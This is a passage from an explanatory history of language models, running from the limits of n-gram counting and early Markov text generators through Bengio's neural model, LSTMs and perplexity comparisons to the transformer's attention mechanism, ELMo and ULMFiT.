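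Yet there was evidence that much better prediction was possible. When IBM and others repeated Shannon's guessing experiments to look for weaknesses in their models, people easily improved on the models' predictions. They used grammar, common sense and knowledge of the subject, none of which a table of phrases contains in any general form.

Goodman tested how much n-gram models improved when every known improvement was combined. With Kneser–Ney smoothing and about 280 million words of business news, extending phrases from four words to five saved 0.06 bits per word, which lowered perplexity by about 4%. A sixth word saved another 0.02 bits and a seventh 0.01. Grouping similar words into classes, so that seeing "party on Wednesday" raises the estimated probability of "party on Tuesday", saved about 0.2 bits with a small corpus but only 0.1 with the largest. The full combination cut perplexity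 by 41% compared with an ordinary trigram model, but made the model very roughly 32 times as large. In a similar test without punctuation, perplexity fell by 38%, but speech recognition errors fell by only 8.9%.

Among these techniques, the cache shows especially clearly that lower loss doesn't always make a model more useful. A cache raises the probability of words that have already appeared in the document, since writers repeat themselves. At small and medium corpus sizes, it accounted for most of the improvement in loss. But it did not reduce recognition errors, and sometimes increased them, partly because the recogniser's own mistakes went into the cache.

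Goodman concluded that trigrams remained the standard because no known improvement was worth the trouble. He admitted in a footnote to being "pessimistic about almost everything", but he thought a small neural network from Yoshua Bengio's group was very promising. Expectations were even lower outside the field. According to *The Long, Strange Journey of Language Models*, AI researchers for decades saw language models as a statistical hack for cleaning up data, with no promise as a route to general intelligence.

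A pessimist who extended the curves of 2001 would have forecast years of small gains that took more and more resources, and this is roughly what happened with n-gram models. The forecast was wrong for language models as a whole because it depended on their continuing to count phrases.

### Programs that wrote

Hobbyists also used n-gram models to generate text for fun. In 1972 Bill Gosper described a procedure in HAKMEM, a collection of programming tricks from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It is a computerized version of Shannon's method that chooses each letter by matching the last three typed. The text editor Emacs later included a similar program called Dissociated Press.

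The earliest clear example *A Brief History of Markov Chains* gives of this kind of computer-written text is from a 1976 textbook by William Bennett, who seems to have invented the method independently. Brian Hayes described it in *Scientific American* in 1983. The next year *Byte* magazine printed the code for Travesty, a version by Hugh Kenner and Joseph O'Rourke, so anyone with a home computer could scramble a favourite author's writing.

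From 1984, Rob Pike and Bruce Ellis posted computer-written messages to the discussion network Usenet under the name Mark V. Shaney, a pun on "Markov chain". Unlike readers of Travesty, Shaney's readers did not know that a program had written the text. The program drew on other people's posts, so its messages had the group's vocabulary and complaints. Some readers took Shaney for an odd but real person, though the evidence is anecdotal and does not show how long they were fooled.

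The program Stu-Bot is better documented, because a colleague of its programmer described it in *Can a Computer Ever Learn to Talk?* (Mitchell, 2019). In Michael Crichton's 1995 novel *The Lost World*, the fictional mathematician Ian Malcolm lectures at the Santa Fe Institute, a real research centre. People began asking the institute's library for Malcolm's papers. According to Mitchell, the younger researchers then gave Malcolm a page on the institute's website, and one of them wrote Stu-Bot to generate titles for Malcolm's publications, using word-pair statistics from the papers of Stuart Kauffman, a scientist there.

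Mitchell demonstrates the method on a single sentence of Kauffman's, in which "the" occurs five times and "laws" follows it twice. Starting from "the", the program can produce "The Laws Governing the Capacity to Evolve", a plausible title that does not occur in the original sentence. Only three steps allow more than one next word: "laws" after "the" (probability 2/5), "the" after "governing" (1/2) and "capacity" after "the" (1/5). The program will therefore produce this title about once in 25 attempts.

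The page stayed up for several months, until the institute's management found it and took it down. Mitchell doesn't know how many visitors believed it. The library requests came before the page existed, so they aren't evidence that Stu-Bot's writing convinced anyone. Much of the page's plausibility came from its form and setting, since titles are short, scientific titles can be obscure without arousing suspicion, and the website belonged to a respected institute. Stu-Bot's prose turned into nonsense after the first several words.

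Careful choice of source text can stretch this a little. Montfort, in *The Living History and Surprising Diversity of Computer-Generated Text*, reprints part of a 2018 novel that Milton Läufer made with a Markov chain from Ernest Hemingway's *The Old Man and the Sea* and Cormac McCarthy's *The Road*. Both books have few proper names, so jumps between them are harder to notice, and abrupt changes suit a dazed journey through a ruined landscape. But the joins are still easy to find. The phrase "and after a while" occurs in many places, and the program uses it to jump from one to another. A boy stops shaking, and after a while a child stops shivering, and after a while some screaming stops. The passage has a consistent mood, but nothing that happens in it has consequences.

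### Why more counting did not give coherence

In 2017 the physicists Henry Lin and Max Tegmark offered a mathematical reason for this failure. They used mutual information, the average number of bits that knowing one symbol saves in predicting another some distance away. As that distance grows, mutual information falls exponentially in a Markov chain but much more slowly in real text.

Markov's own table shows how the exponential fall comes about. The probability of a vowel is 0.13 after a vowel and 0.66 after a consonant, so the first letter shifts the probability by −0.53. In a chain with this table, each further step multiplies the shift by −0.53 again:

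shift after d letters = (−0.53)^d

The shift is 0.28 after two letters and less than 0.002 after ten. The mutual information is roughly proportional to the square of the shift, so it shrinks by a factor of about 3.6 with every letter. In a trigram or 5-gram model, the state is the last few words instead of the last letter. The decay is then slower but still exponential over long enough distances, provided the chain does not get trapped in a cycle or in one part of the corpus.

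Lin and Tegmark measured mutual information between characters in Wikipedia text and found that it decays close to a power law, falling by about the same factor each time the distance doubles. Dependence that halves with every doubling of distance is still about a thousandth of its strength between neighbours at 1,024 symbols, whereas dependence that decays exponentially, halving with every symbol, has practically vanished after fifty.

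Their explanation was that language has a nested structure. Words form phrases, phrases form sentences, and sentences form paragraphs. In such a tree, two words that are d words apart may be connected through only about log d levels. If dependence falls exponentially with the number of levels, it falls as

e^(−a log d) = d^(−a)

which is a power law in the distance along the text. The result also fits the entropy estimates of Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, which were still falling at 10,000 characters of context.

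The argument shows that an n-gram model must miss some of the structure in real text. It is less clear that the missing structure is what makes text coherent. An article about Khrushchev repeats his name throughout, which is enough to create long-range dependence, and a cache of recent words can capture much of that dependence without making the text more coherent. The theorem also concerns the limit of very long distances, so a sufficiently large chain can imitate the slow decay of dependence across a whole essay. It applies to any model with a fixed window, which is one reason some people later called GPT-2 a giant Markov chain. For n-grams, the more practical obstacle was sparsity, because a context long enough to keep a paragraph coherent almost never appears in the corpus.

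### Phrases of any length

In 2024, Jiacheng Liu and colleagues removed the limit on phrase length with infini-gram, a system built from as many as five trillion tokens, more than twice as many as Brants and colleagues used. It stores a suffix array instead of a table of counts. This index lists every position in the corpus in alphabetical order of the text that starts there. All occurrences of a phrase are next to each other, so the program can count a phrase of any length in a fraction of a second. To predict a token, it finds the longest ending of the text so far that occurs anywhere in the corpus and looks at what came next.

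The counting model's top guess for the next token was right 47% of the time on text by human writers. In the guessing game of Shlegeris and colleagues, people were right 29% of the time and GPT-3 56%. The texts and tokens were different, so these figures are only loosely comparable, but a pure counting method appears to have beaten people at this task. Mixing its probabilities with those of neural models also lowered the neural models' perplexity considerably.

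Infini-gram still could not write well. In the team's preliminary trials, adding it to a neural model did not help with open-ended writing and could even harm it. It sometimes proposed a completely irrelevant token, and the text then went off topic. A bad prediction in a test passage adds to the loss, but the next prediction still starts from the human author's words, whereas a mistake in generated text becomes part of the context for everything that follows. The main follow-up has been in search. OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, uses an extended infini-gram to find passages in a language model's training data that match its output word for word.

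Infini-gram can find a long match only when somebody has already written the same words. When the wording is new, the longest match shrinks to a few words, and infini-gram works like an ordinary n-gram model. It also cannot use a passage that makes the same point in different words, because it counts only exact matches. Rosenfeld described this weakness in 2000, noting that most language models of the time treated "bank" as no closer to "loan" than to "Brazil".

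## Early neural language models, 2000 to 2016

Yoshua Bengio's group in Montreal built the small neural network that Goodman found promising in 2001. It was designed to learn which words are alike and so fix the weakness that Rosenfeld had described. Bengio, Ducharme and Vincent presented a first version in 2000, and *A Neural Probabilistic Language Model* (Bengio, Ducharme and colleagues, 2003) gave the full account. By 2016, larger networks of other designs predicted text far better than n-gram models did. They also wrote better text, though it was harder to say how much better.

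### Words as vectors

Bengio and colleagues wanted a training sentence such as "The cat is walking in the bedroom" to make "A dog was running in a room" almost as likely. N-gram counts can't do that, because the two sentences share no pair of neighbouring words. The network can, because it stores each word as a vector, a list of 30 to 100 numbers. The numbers start out random, and training adjusts them so that words that occur in similar places tend to end up with similar vectors. Similar vectors lead to similar predictions, so what the network learns from a sentence about a cat also applies, to some extent, to dogs.

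In the toy corpus, "cat" and "mouse" both follow "the" and come before verbs, so the network would probably give them similar vectors. It could then give "slept" a fair probability after "mouse" because "slept" follows "cat" in the corpus. Kneser–Ney smoothing gave "slept" a probability of only 0.03 after "mouse", the same as "floor".

To predict a word from the four before it, the network goes through these steps:

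1. Look up the vectors of the four words and join them end to end into one long list, x.
2. Calculate a set of weighted sums of x and squeeze each one into the range from −1 to 1 with the function tanh. The results form the hidden layer.
3. Calculate a score for every word in the vocabulary, each a weighted sum of the hidden layer.
4. Turn the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total.

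In symbols:

y = b + U tanh(d + Hx)

P(word i) = e^(yᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(yⱼ)

The weights H and U, the offsets b and d, and the word vectors are the network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The program works through the corpus one word at a time, and after each prediction it changes the parameters slightly to make the actual next word more probable.

The network that did best on the Brown Corpus had about 2.2 million parameters. A table of every five-word sequence from its 16,383-word vocabulary would need about 10²¹ entries. After training on 800,000 words, the network had a perplexity of 276 by itself and 252 when the researchers averaged its probabilities with those of a trigram model. The best n-gram model scored 312. Increasing the context from two words to four also helped the network but hardly improved the n-gram models.

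The advantage was smaller on 14 million words of Associated Press news, where the network (again with a trigram model) scored 109 and the best n-gram model 117. Word vectors might matter less when there is more text to count, but the network also showed no sign of having learned all it could. It had gone through the text only five times, which took three weeks on 40 processors. Nearly all of the computation was in step 3, because the softmax needs a score for every word in the vocabulary, whereas an n-gram model can look up one word without scoring the others.

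Later work suggests that a lack of computing power was a large part of the problem. *Revisiting Simple Neural Probabilistic Language Models* scaled up the 2003 design on modern hardware and found that it did much better than expected on word-level tests.

### A state carried forward

Bengio's network has a fixed window, and anything further back has no effect. A recurrent network does away with the window. It reads the text one token at a time and keeps a list of numbers, the state, which it updates at each step. If xₜ is the token at step t and hₜ is the state after reading it, then

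hₜ = tanh(W xₜ + V hₜ₋₁ + b)

W and V are tables of weights, the same at every step. The new state depends on the new token and the old state, and through the old state on every earlier token. The network then calculates scores from hₜ and applies a softmax, as before.

Karpathy (2015), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Recurrent Neural Networks*, illustrates this with a network that has a vocabulary of only four letters and learns to spell "hello". The first "l" should lead to another "l" and the second to "o", so the network has to use its state to tell the two cases apart. The untrained network reads "h" and produces scores of 1.0 for "h", 2.2 for "e", −3.0 for "l" and 4.1 for "o". The softmax turns these into probabilities of about 4%, 13%, 0.1% and 84%. The correct letter, "e", therefore has a surprise of 3 bits. One training step might raise its score from 2.2 to 2.3 and lower the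 others a little, and after many such steps the correct letters get the highest scores.

In *Recurrent neural network based language model*, Mikolov, Karafiát and colleagues (2010) trained recurrent networks for speech recognition on 6.4 million words of newspaper text. A 5-gram model with Kneser–Ney smoothing had a perplexity of 221, and the best single network had 171. The team also let the networks keep learning as they processed the test text. This works somewhat like a cache, except that if "dog" keeps appearing, "cat" becomes more probable too. Three such networks together had a perplexity of 128, and the recogniser's word error rate fell from 13.5% to 11.3%.

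Improvements to n-gram models had often shrunk as the corpus grew, but Mikolov and colleagues found that the gain from adding a neural network increased. Adding one to the 5-gram model cut perplexity by 19% with 200,000 words of training text, 22% with a million and 29% with 6.4 million, although the last network was also larger. They declared that they were breaking the "myth that language modeling is just about counting n-grams".

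Researchers were slow to give up on n-grams. A 2012 workshop was titled "Will We Ever Really Replace the N-gram Model?", and the closing heading of Mikolov's (2012) talk at Google, *Statistical Language Models Based on Neural Networks*, was "Finally Beyond N-grams?" One reason for caution was that neural networks took so long to train. The most complex networks of 2010 needed several weeks to train on 6.4 million words, while Brants and colleagues had already counted n-grams in two trillion words.

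### Why distant information fades in training

A recurrent network can in principle carry information forward indefinitely, but it has to learn which information to keep. Suppose an opening bracket should affect a prediction thirty letters later. To learn this, training has to trace the prediction error back through thirty updates of the network's state, and each update multiplies the error signal by some factor. If the factor is 0.8, about a hundred-thousandth of the signal remains after 50 steps. If it is 1.1, the signal grows more than a hundredfold.

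Sutskever, Martens and Hinton (2011), in *Generating Text with Recurrent Neural Networks*, explain that decay is the more common case, and that this problem led to the near abandonment of research on recurrent networks. Runaway growth has an easy remedy, which is to cut the signal off at a maximum value. (In a footnote to *Generating Sequences With Recurrent Neural Networks*, Graves (2013) admits to having used this trick in every earlier paper on the subject and forgotten to mention it.)

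Decay is harder to fix. In 1997 Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published a design called long short-term memory, or LSTM, which adds a second list of numbers, the memory cells c:

cₜ = fₜ × cₜ₋₁ + iₜ × gₜ

hₜ = oₜ × tanh(cₜ)

Here g is the new content the network might store. The gates f, i and o are numbers between 0 and 1 that the network calculates at every step from the current token and the previous state. The forget gate f sets how much old memory to keep, the input gate i sets how much new content to add, and the output gate o sets how much of the memory appears in the state.

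Along this path the old memory is only multiplied by f, so an error signal travelling back through the cell is also multiplied by f at each step. If f is 0.99, about 60% of the signal is left after 50 steps. A network can therefore learn to store a value in a cell when a quotation opens, keep f near 1 and i near 0 until the quotation closes, and then clear the cell.

LSTMs do learn this in practice. In *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks* (2015), Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei trained them to predict *War and Peace* and the Linux source code one character at a time, then looked at individual cells. One cell was active only inside quotations. Another started each line at a high value and declined with every character, so its value indicated the position in the line. The quotation cell kept working for about 230 characters, although training had traced errors back over only 100.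 The researchers suspected that the cell had developed on shorter quotations and then worked on longer ones.

Sutskever and colleagues tried to solve the problem without LSTM cells. They used a training method that accounts for changes in the slope of the loss, and they gave each character its own weights for updating the state. Their network had 4.9 million parameters and trained for five days on eight graphics processors, and they called it arguably the deepest and largest neural network ever trained. But by 2015, according to Karpathy, most people in the field were using LSTMs.

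### The scores

Graves trained an LSTM on the Penn Treebank and reached a perplexity of 126, or 117 when the network kept learning during the test, compared with 141 for a 5-gram model. A 2014 LSTM by Wojciech Zaremba, Ilya Sutskever and Oriol Vinyals improved this to 78.4, according to slides by Kim, Jernite and colleagues. Their own model, described in *Character-Aware Neural Language Models* (2015), built word vectors from spelling and matched the best existing results on the same test set with 60% fewer parameters.

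But the Penn Treebank is small, and large recurrent networks had so far been useful mainly in combination with n-grams. On the One Billion Word Benchmark, a plain recurrent network from 2015 scored 68.3 by itself, slightly worse than the 5-gram model's 67.6. *Exploring the Limits of Language Modeling* (Jozefowicz, Vinyals and colleagues, 2016) reported a score of 30.0 for an LSTM with about a billion parameters, trained at Google for three weeks on 32 graphics processors. The previous best single model had scored 51.3 with 20 billion parameters. Ten LSTMs combined with a counting model scored 23.7.

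The table's last column gives each gain in bits, because a given drop in perplexity means more when perplexity is already low.

| Source | Test set | Counting model | Neural model | Bits saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio and colleagues, 2003 | Brown Corpus | 312 | 252, with a trigram model | 0.31 per word |
| Bengio and colleagues, 2003 | Associated Press news | 117 | 109, with a trigram model | 0.10 per word |
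| Mikolov and colleagues, 2010 | *Wall Street Journal* speech task | 221 | 171 | 0.37 per word |
| Sutskever and colleagues, 2011 | Wikipedia, plain text | 1.66 bits per character | 1.60 bits per character | 0.06 per character |
| Graves, 2013 | Penn Treebank | 141 | 117, learning during the test | 0.27 per word |
| Zaremba and colleagues, 2014 | Penn Treebank | 141 | 78 | 0.85 per word |
| Jozefowicz and colleagues, 2016 | One Billion Word Benchmark | 67.6 | 30.0 | 1.17 per word |

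The 2011 comparison is with the sequence memoizer, a counting method without a fixed limit on context. PAQ, a compression program that mixes many hand-picked models, still beat both the network and the memoizer, with 1.51 bits per character. Graves also tested a network on Wikipedia and got 1.67 bits per character, or 1.33 when the network continued to learn during the test. His test included the pages' formatting code, so his figures can't be compared with those of Sutskever and colleagues.

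Goodman's combination of every known improvement saved about 0.76 bits per word compared with an ordinary trigram model. By 2016 a single network saved more than that compared with a stronger 5-gram model, though on different text. Much of the gain came from size. When Jozefowicz and colleagues increased the number of units in otherwise similar LSTMs from 512 to 1,024 to 2,048, perplexity fell from 54.1 to 48.2 to 43.7. Their best models were the largest that fitted into a graphics processor's memory. The improvement was greatest for rare words, where an n-gram model has the fewest examples to count.

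Long memory seems to have contributed less. On the same benchmark, *N-gram Language Modeling using Recurrent Neural Network Estimation* (2017) found that an LSTM restricted to about the last dozen words did nearly as well as an unrestricted one. The networks mostly made better use of words that a long n-gram could also have covered, given enough examples. However, this benchmark shuffles its sentences, so a network could set the record without learning anything about how to write a paragraph.

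### What the networks wrote

Sutskever and colleagues gave a network trained on Wikipedia the opening "The meaning of life is". The network continued with "the tradition of the ancient human reproduction", and soon wrote "In 1996 the primary rapford undergoes an effort". This output was the most intriguing of fewer than ten attempts. The network wrote one letter at a time, so it had to learn spelling from scratch. Most of its words are real, and those it made up, such as "homosomalist", look like English.

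A small experiment with citations is more informative than the long sample. The researchers gave a network trained on scientific papers either "(ABC et al" or "ABC et al" to continue. After the first, it added a comma, a year and a closing bracket, as in "(ABC et al., 2003)". After the second, it put only the year in brackets. The string "(ABC et al" did not occur in the training text, so a method that looks for exact matches would have had to use a shorter string without the bracket. The network also closed brackets and quotation marks about 30 characters after opening them. A model that counts character sequences would need 31-grams to do the same.

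Graves's LSTM kept up formatting over much longer stretches. It opened its imitation Wikipedia articles with headers and put the "See also" lists near the end. But the last complete article in the training text was about intercontinental ballistic missiles, and missiles appeared throughout the sample, in passages about France, slavery and the 1990s. Graves observed that the text made no sense beyond short phrases.

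The 2016 system wrote the best sentences. Some would pass in a newspaper, such as "Check back for updates on this breaking news story." Others have errors that are noticeable only on a second look. One places a gathering at Hever Castle, which is in Kent, "on Long Beach". Another contains the claim that coffee and cacao products "can do no harm on the body". Jozefowicz and colleagues removed short and politically incorrect sentences but didn't otherwise select the samples. Because the training text was shuffled, each sentence has its own subject, so the sample doesn't show whether the model could have stayed on one subject.

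Karpathy's essay of May 2015 brought text written by neural networks to a much larger audience. Karpathy trained LSTMs on several collections of text and released the program so that readers could train their own. A network trained on Paul Graham's essays about start-ups produced "a company is a meeting to think to investors". When Karpathy made it choose the most likely letter almost every time, it repeated one phrase about start-ups endlessly. A network trained on Shakespeare formatted its text as a play, with speakers' names and lines such as "They would be ruled after this chamber".

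The most striking samples imitated text with a strict format. A network trained on a textbook of algebraic geometry wrote typesetting code that almost worked. After a few repairs by hand, the code produced pages of plausible-looking mathematics, including a theorem with the note "Proof omitted." Another network, trained on 474 megabytes of Linux code, learned to indent lines, close brackets and add comments. It sometimes began a new file by reproducing the standard software licence.

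Most of the mistakes in these samples involve something earlier in the text. The mathematics network opened a proof and closed it as a lemma. The code used variables it had never defined, tested whether a variable equaled itself, and returned values from functions declared to return nothing. Karpathy found that some of these mistakes became less common with larger networks. None of the samples makes a point, though, and the code does nothing useful even when its brackets are correct.

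Researchers who had seen similar samples expected different things from larger networks. Sutskever and colleagues thought that with millions of units and billions of connections, "brute force alone" might be enough to reach a much higher standard. Graves wrote that a larger network or more data might make the text more realistic, but that it "seems futile to expect meaningful language" from a machine that had never experienced the world the words refer to. Sutskever and colleagues' guess has held up better, since GPT-2, which had 1.5 billion parameters and a different design, learned to write coherent paragraphs from text alone.

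### Goldberg's reply to Karpathy

Thomas (2025) recalls in *Revisiting Karpathy's 'The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Recurrent Neural Networks'* that Karpathy's essay went viral. A link post on the forum LessWrong, with the same title as the essay, introduced it with the line "Latest AI success implies that strong AI may be near."

The computer scientist Yoav Goldberg liked Karpathy's essay but thought most readers were impressed for the wrong reasons. In *The unreasonable effectiveness of Character-level Language Models*, he wrote a character n-gram model in about 30 lines of code and trained it on Karpathy's Shakespeare file. The model had no smoothing and was essentially Shannon's 1948 method with a computer to look up the matches. With two letters of context the output was poor, but with four it already read like English. With seven or ten, Goldberg judged it "on par" with Karpathy's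 samples.

Goldberg made an exception for source code. The n-gram model's Linux code was "pretty much junk" with ten characters of context. With 20 it looked quite good but still had errors in its brackets and indentation. A programmer could add a rule to keep track of open brackets, but the LSTM had apparently learned to do this by itself. Goldberg found that very impressive, provided Karpathy had not picked unusually good examples.

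The study by Karpathy and colleagues the following month supports the exception without relying on selected samples. They found cells that kept track of quotations and brackets, and the LSTM outperformed a 20-gram model most on characters that depend on distant context.

The same study shows why Goldberg's comparison of the Shakespeare samples is not enough to judge how good the two methods are. On *War and Peace*, the best recurrent network had a loss of 1.077 per character and a smoothed 20-gram model had 1.195, so the network was about 10% better at predicting the novel. On Linux code the figures were 0.84 and 0.889, a gain of less than 6%. Someone judging by samples would have expected a larger gain on code, because the difference is obvious there and hard to see in the Shakespeare. A likely reason is that code is repetitive, so a long n-gram predicts most of it well, and the brackets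 it gets wrong are a small share of the characters, even though a programmer notices them at once. Readers expect some obscurity in imitation Shakespeare and may not notice when one model's word choices are slightly better than another's.

The n-gram model also owes some of its fluency to copying. Many ten-letter strings occur only once in a file of 4.4 million characters, and after such a string the program can only continue as Shakespeare did. Goldberg did not measure how much it copied.

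Even so, Goldberg was right to check whether a much older method could produce the same effect. If it can, a sample is little evidence of progress, however well it reads. N-gram models could also produce passable Shakespeare, but those using up to 20 characters could not reproduce the nested brackets. The LessWrong post drew its conclusion about strong AI without any such comparison.

Samples are more useful when one person compares two systems on the same kind of writing. The blogger Gwern trained character-level recurrent networks to imitate various authors, then in 2019 trained the smallest GPT-2 further on poetry and found its poems much better. But GPT-2 was also trained on a much larger collection of poems, so even this comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the new design.

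## The transformer and GPT-1, 2017 to 2018

GPT-2 used the transformer, a design that eight researchers, most of them at Google, had introduced for translation in 2017. Translation systems already combined recurrent networks with an operation called attention, which lets a network draw directly on any earlier word. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) dropped the recurrence and kept the attention. In 2017 and 2018, other researchers found that a network trained to predict text was a good starting point for many other tasks.

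### Attention, step by step

The toy model of word pairs uses only the last "the" in "the mouse ate the", so it gives "cheese" and "floor" the same probability of coming next. To give "cheese" a higher probability, a model has to use "ate".

A transformer starts with a vector for each token, as Bengio's network did. It multiplies each vector by three tables of weights to get three new vectors: a query, a key and a value. The query is for finding useful earlier tokens, the key is what other positions' queries are compared with, and the value is the information that the token passes on. For the last "the", the network then does the following:

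1. Multiply its query by the key of each token so far, number by number, and add up the products. A large total means a good match.
2. Divide each total by the square root of the key's length.
3. Turn the results into weights that add up to 1, using the softmax function.
4. Add up the values of all the tokens, each multiplied by its weight.

Suppose the query is (2, 0, 1, 0). The keys have four numbers, so step 2 divides by 2. All the numbers here are invented.

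| Token | Key | Match | Divided by 2 | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | (0, 1, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0.04 | (0, 0) |
| mouse | (1, 0, 0, 1) | 2 | 1 | 0.11 | (0, 1) |
| ate | (2, 0, 2, 0) | 6 | 3 | 0.81 | (1, 0) |
| the | (0, 1, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0.04 | (0, 0) |

The weighted sum of the values is (0.81, 0.11). If the first number means that food is likely to come next, later parts of the network can use it to raise the score of "cheese" above that of "floor". In a real network the numbers have no such labels. Training adjusts the three tables of weights, like all the other parameters, to reduce the loss.

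For all positions together the formula is

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

The rows of Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values, and d is the length of a key. Without the division by √d, long vectors would give very large dot products. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that the softmax would then leave almost no error signal for training.

During training, the program receives the whole text, including the tokens it must learn to predict. To keep it from using those tokens, it sets the match with every later token to minus infinity, which gives that token a weight of zero. Attention ignores word order, which is why both copies of "the" have the same key in the table. To correct this, the transformer adds a vector for the position to each token's own vector before the first step.

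A single weighted sum blurs together whatever it combines, so each layer runs several attention operations in parallel, each with its own weights. These operations are called heads, and the original transformer had eight per layer. One head could pick out the verb while another picks out its subject. A small network then processes each position separately and passes the result to the next layer, which repeats the procedure with its own weights.

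### What the transformer gained over recurrence

A recurrent network has to fit everything it has read into a state of fixed size, and *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) points out that this gets harder as the text gets longer. Information from a word must also pass through 100 state updates to affect a prediction 100 tokens later, while an attention layer connects any two positions in its window in one step.

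Transformers also train faster. A recurrent network cannot compute its state after word 500 until it has the state after word 499. A transformer in training already has every word of the passage, so it can process all the positions at once, in a few large multiplications that graphics processors do quickly. One pass over 512 tokens gives 512 predictions to learn from. Engineers could also train a recurrent network on many separate passages at a time, but Vaswani and colleagues note that memory limits this when the passages are long. Because a transformer can use more processors at once, researchers could train larger models on more text in the same time. The program still writes one token at a time, since each new token depends on the one it has just picked.

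The larger of the two translation models in "Attention Is All You Need" trained for three and a half days on eight graphics processors. It scored 28.4 BLEU on English-to-German translation, over two points above the best earlier result, including results from several models combined.

An attention layer compares every position with every other, so the computation it needs grows quickly with the length of the text. For n tokens and vectors of length d, this computation grows with n² × d, compared with n × d² for a recurrent layer. At the size used in GPT-1, 512 tokens and vectors of 768 numbers, an attention layer needs about two-thirds as much computation as a recurrent layer by this measure. With ten times as many tokens, it needs nearly seven times as much as a recurrent layer. Transformers therefore had a limited window of text.

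### How much context the networks used

Khandelwal, He and colleagues (2018), in *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away*, measured how much context a recurrent network used. They tested a trained LSTM on newspaper text from the Penn Treebank and on Wikipedia articles. Perplexity rose by only about 1% when they cut off everything beyond the last 150 words of the newspaper text or the last 250 of the Wikipedia text, so the network used about 200 words on average.

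The network used most of these words only roughly. Shuffling the most recent 20 words made its predictions much worse, but shuffling earlier 20-word stretches had far less effect. The researchers could shuffle or reverse everything more than 50 words back without affecting the predictions. Replacing those distant words with random ones did make the predictions worse, so the network still used information about which words had appeared. At that distance, it barely distinguished "the cat chased the mouse" from "the mouse chased the cat". This fits Graves's sample, in which missiles kept turning up.

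How much context the LSTM used also depended on the word it was predicting. It used only the last 10 words to predict words such as "the" and "a", but more than 200 to predict rare words. Larger and smaller networks showed the same pattern. But both training corpora were small, with 0.9 and 2.1 million words, and an LSTM trained on far more text might have learned to use distant words more precisely.

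Early transformers used less context than the models before them. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Transformer-XL*, explain that researchers had been cutting the training text into separate segments, in one case of a few hundred characters. No information passed between segments, so the first few symbols of each had almost no context. Transformer-XL stores the vectors it computes for one segment and uses them when processing the next. It also encodes the distance between tokens instead of each token's position in its segment, because otherwise the third token of the old segment and the third token of the new one would appear to be in the same place.

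To compare designs, Dai and colleagues estimated the context length beyond which adding more words no longer helped noticeably. *A Practical Survey on Faster and Lighter Transformers* (2021) gives their figure for LSTMs as about 400 words, twice that of Khandelwal and colleagues, who used a different measure. Transformer-XL's useful context was 80% longer than that of recurrent networks and 450% longer than that of plain transformers. Plain transformers therefore used only about a third as much context as the recurrent networks, because their direct path to distant words reached only those inside the window.

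Transformer-XL set records on five test sets, but longer context cannot account for all of the improvement. On the One Billion Word Benchmark, where long memory is useless because the sentences are shuffled, it reached a perplexity of 21.8, compared with 30.0 for the best single LSTM of 2016, a reduction of 0.46 bits per word. On the much smaller Penn Treebank, its perplexity was 54.5, only slightly better than the 56.9 of the LSTM that Khandelwal and colleagues tested. The new design's advantage seems to have been greater with more training text.

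Dai and colleagues first posted their paper in January 2019, a month before GPT-2. In the final version, from June, they report that a model trained on only about 100 million tokens wrote "reasonably coherent" articles thousands of tokens long. So within a few months of GPT-2, another model was also writing at length.

### From component to starting point

IBM's speech and translation systems used language models only to supply probabilities. By 2017 some researchers were less interested in the probabilities than in what a network had to learn to produce them.

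In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a recurrent network at OpenAI to predict the text of 82 million Amazon product reviews, one byte at a time. Training took a month on four graphics processors. They then ran film reviews through the network and trained a simple classifier to tell favourable reviews from unfavourable ones using the network's internal state. The classifier was right 91.8% of the time on a standard test of single sentences, compared with the previous record of 90.2%, set by a combination of 30 models. With a few dozen to a few hundred labelled examples, the classifier matched or beat systems trained on thousands.

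Most of this ability came from one of the network's 4,096 units, which became known as the sentiment neuron. On a larger set of film reviews, applying a threshold to that unit alone gave the right answer 92.3% of the time, and using all 4,096 units raised this only to 92.9%. The network's training data did not mark which reviews were favourable. Presumably the network tracked the reviewer's mood because an angry review is likely to continue with angry words. The unit also affected what the network wrote. When the researchers fixed it at its positive value, one of the reviews began "Best hammock ever!", and at its negative value the network wrote complaints, though some contained a favourable sentence.

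The skill was narrow. On a large set of business reviews, the network scored 95.2%, slightly below the 95.6% of a simple classifier that used counts of phrases up to five words long. The network did poorly on a test of whether two sentences have related meanings. The researchers thought this was because it was trained only on product reviews, which contain few sentences like those in the test, such as "A sea turtle is hunting for fish".

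Two systems from early 2018 used more general text. Peters, Neumann and colleagues (2018), in *Deep contextualized word representations*, introduced ELMo, which consists of two LSTM language models, one reading forwards and the other backwards. Earlier word vectors were the same wherever a word occurred, so a river bank and a savings bank had a single vector between them. ELMo gives each occurrence its own vector, a weighted sum of the states in the LSTMs' layers at that point:

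ELMo vector = γ × Σⱼ sⱼ hⱼ

Here hⱼ is the state in layer j. The system for the final task learns the weights sⱼ and the scale γ, while the language models stay fixed. Peters and colleagues added these vectors to existing systems for six tasks and set a new record on every one. On a test of answering questions from Wikipedia paragraphs, the score rose from 81.1 to 85.8. ELMo's perplexity on the One Billion Word Benchmark was 39.7, much worse than the 30.0 that a larger network had already reached. Peters and colleagues had used a network half that size to make it practical for other tasks.

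Howard and Ruder (2018), in *Universal Language Model Fine-tuning for Text Classification*, adapted the language model itself to each task. They compared language modelling to ImageNet, the large collection of labelled photographs on which engineers trained image networks before adapting them to a particular job. Their method, ULMFiT, trains an LSTM in three stages. The LSTM learns to predict 103 million words of Wikipedia, then the text of the target task, such as film reviews, and finally learns to assign labels. Fast training in the last stage can erase what the network has already learned, so Howard and Ruder adjusted only the top layer at first, then included the lower layers one by one.

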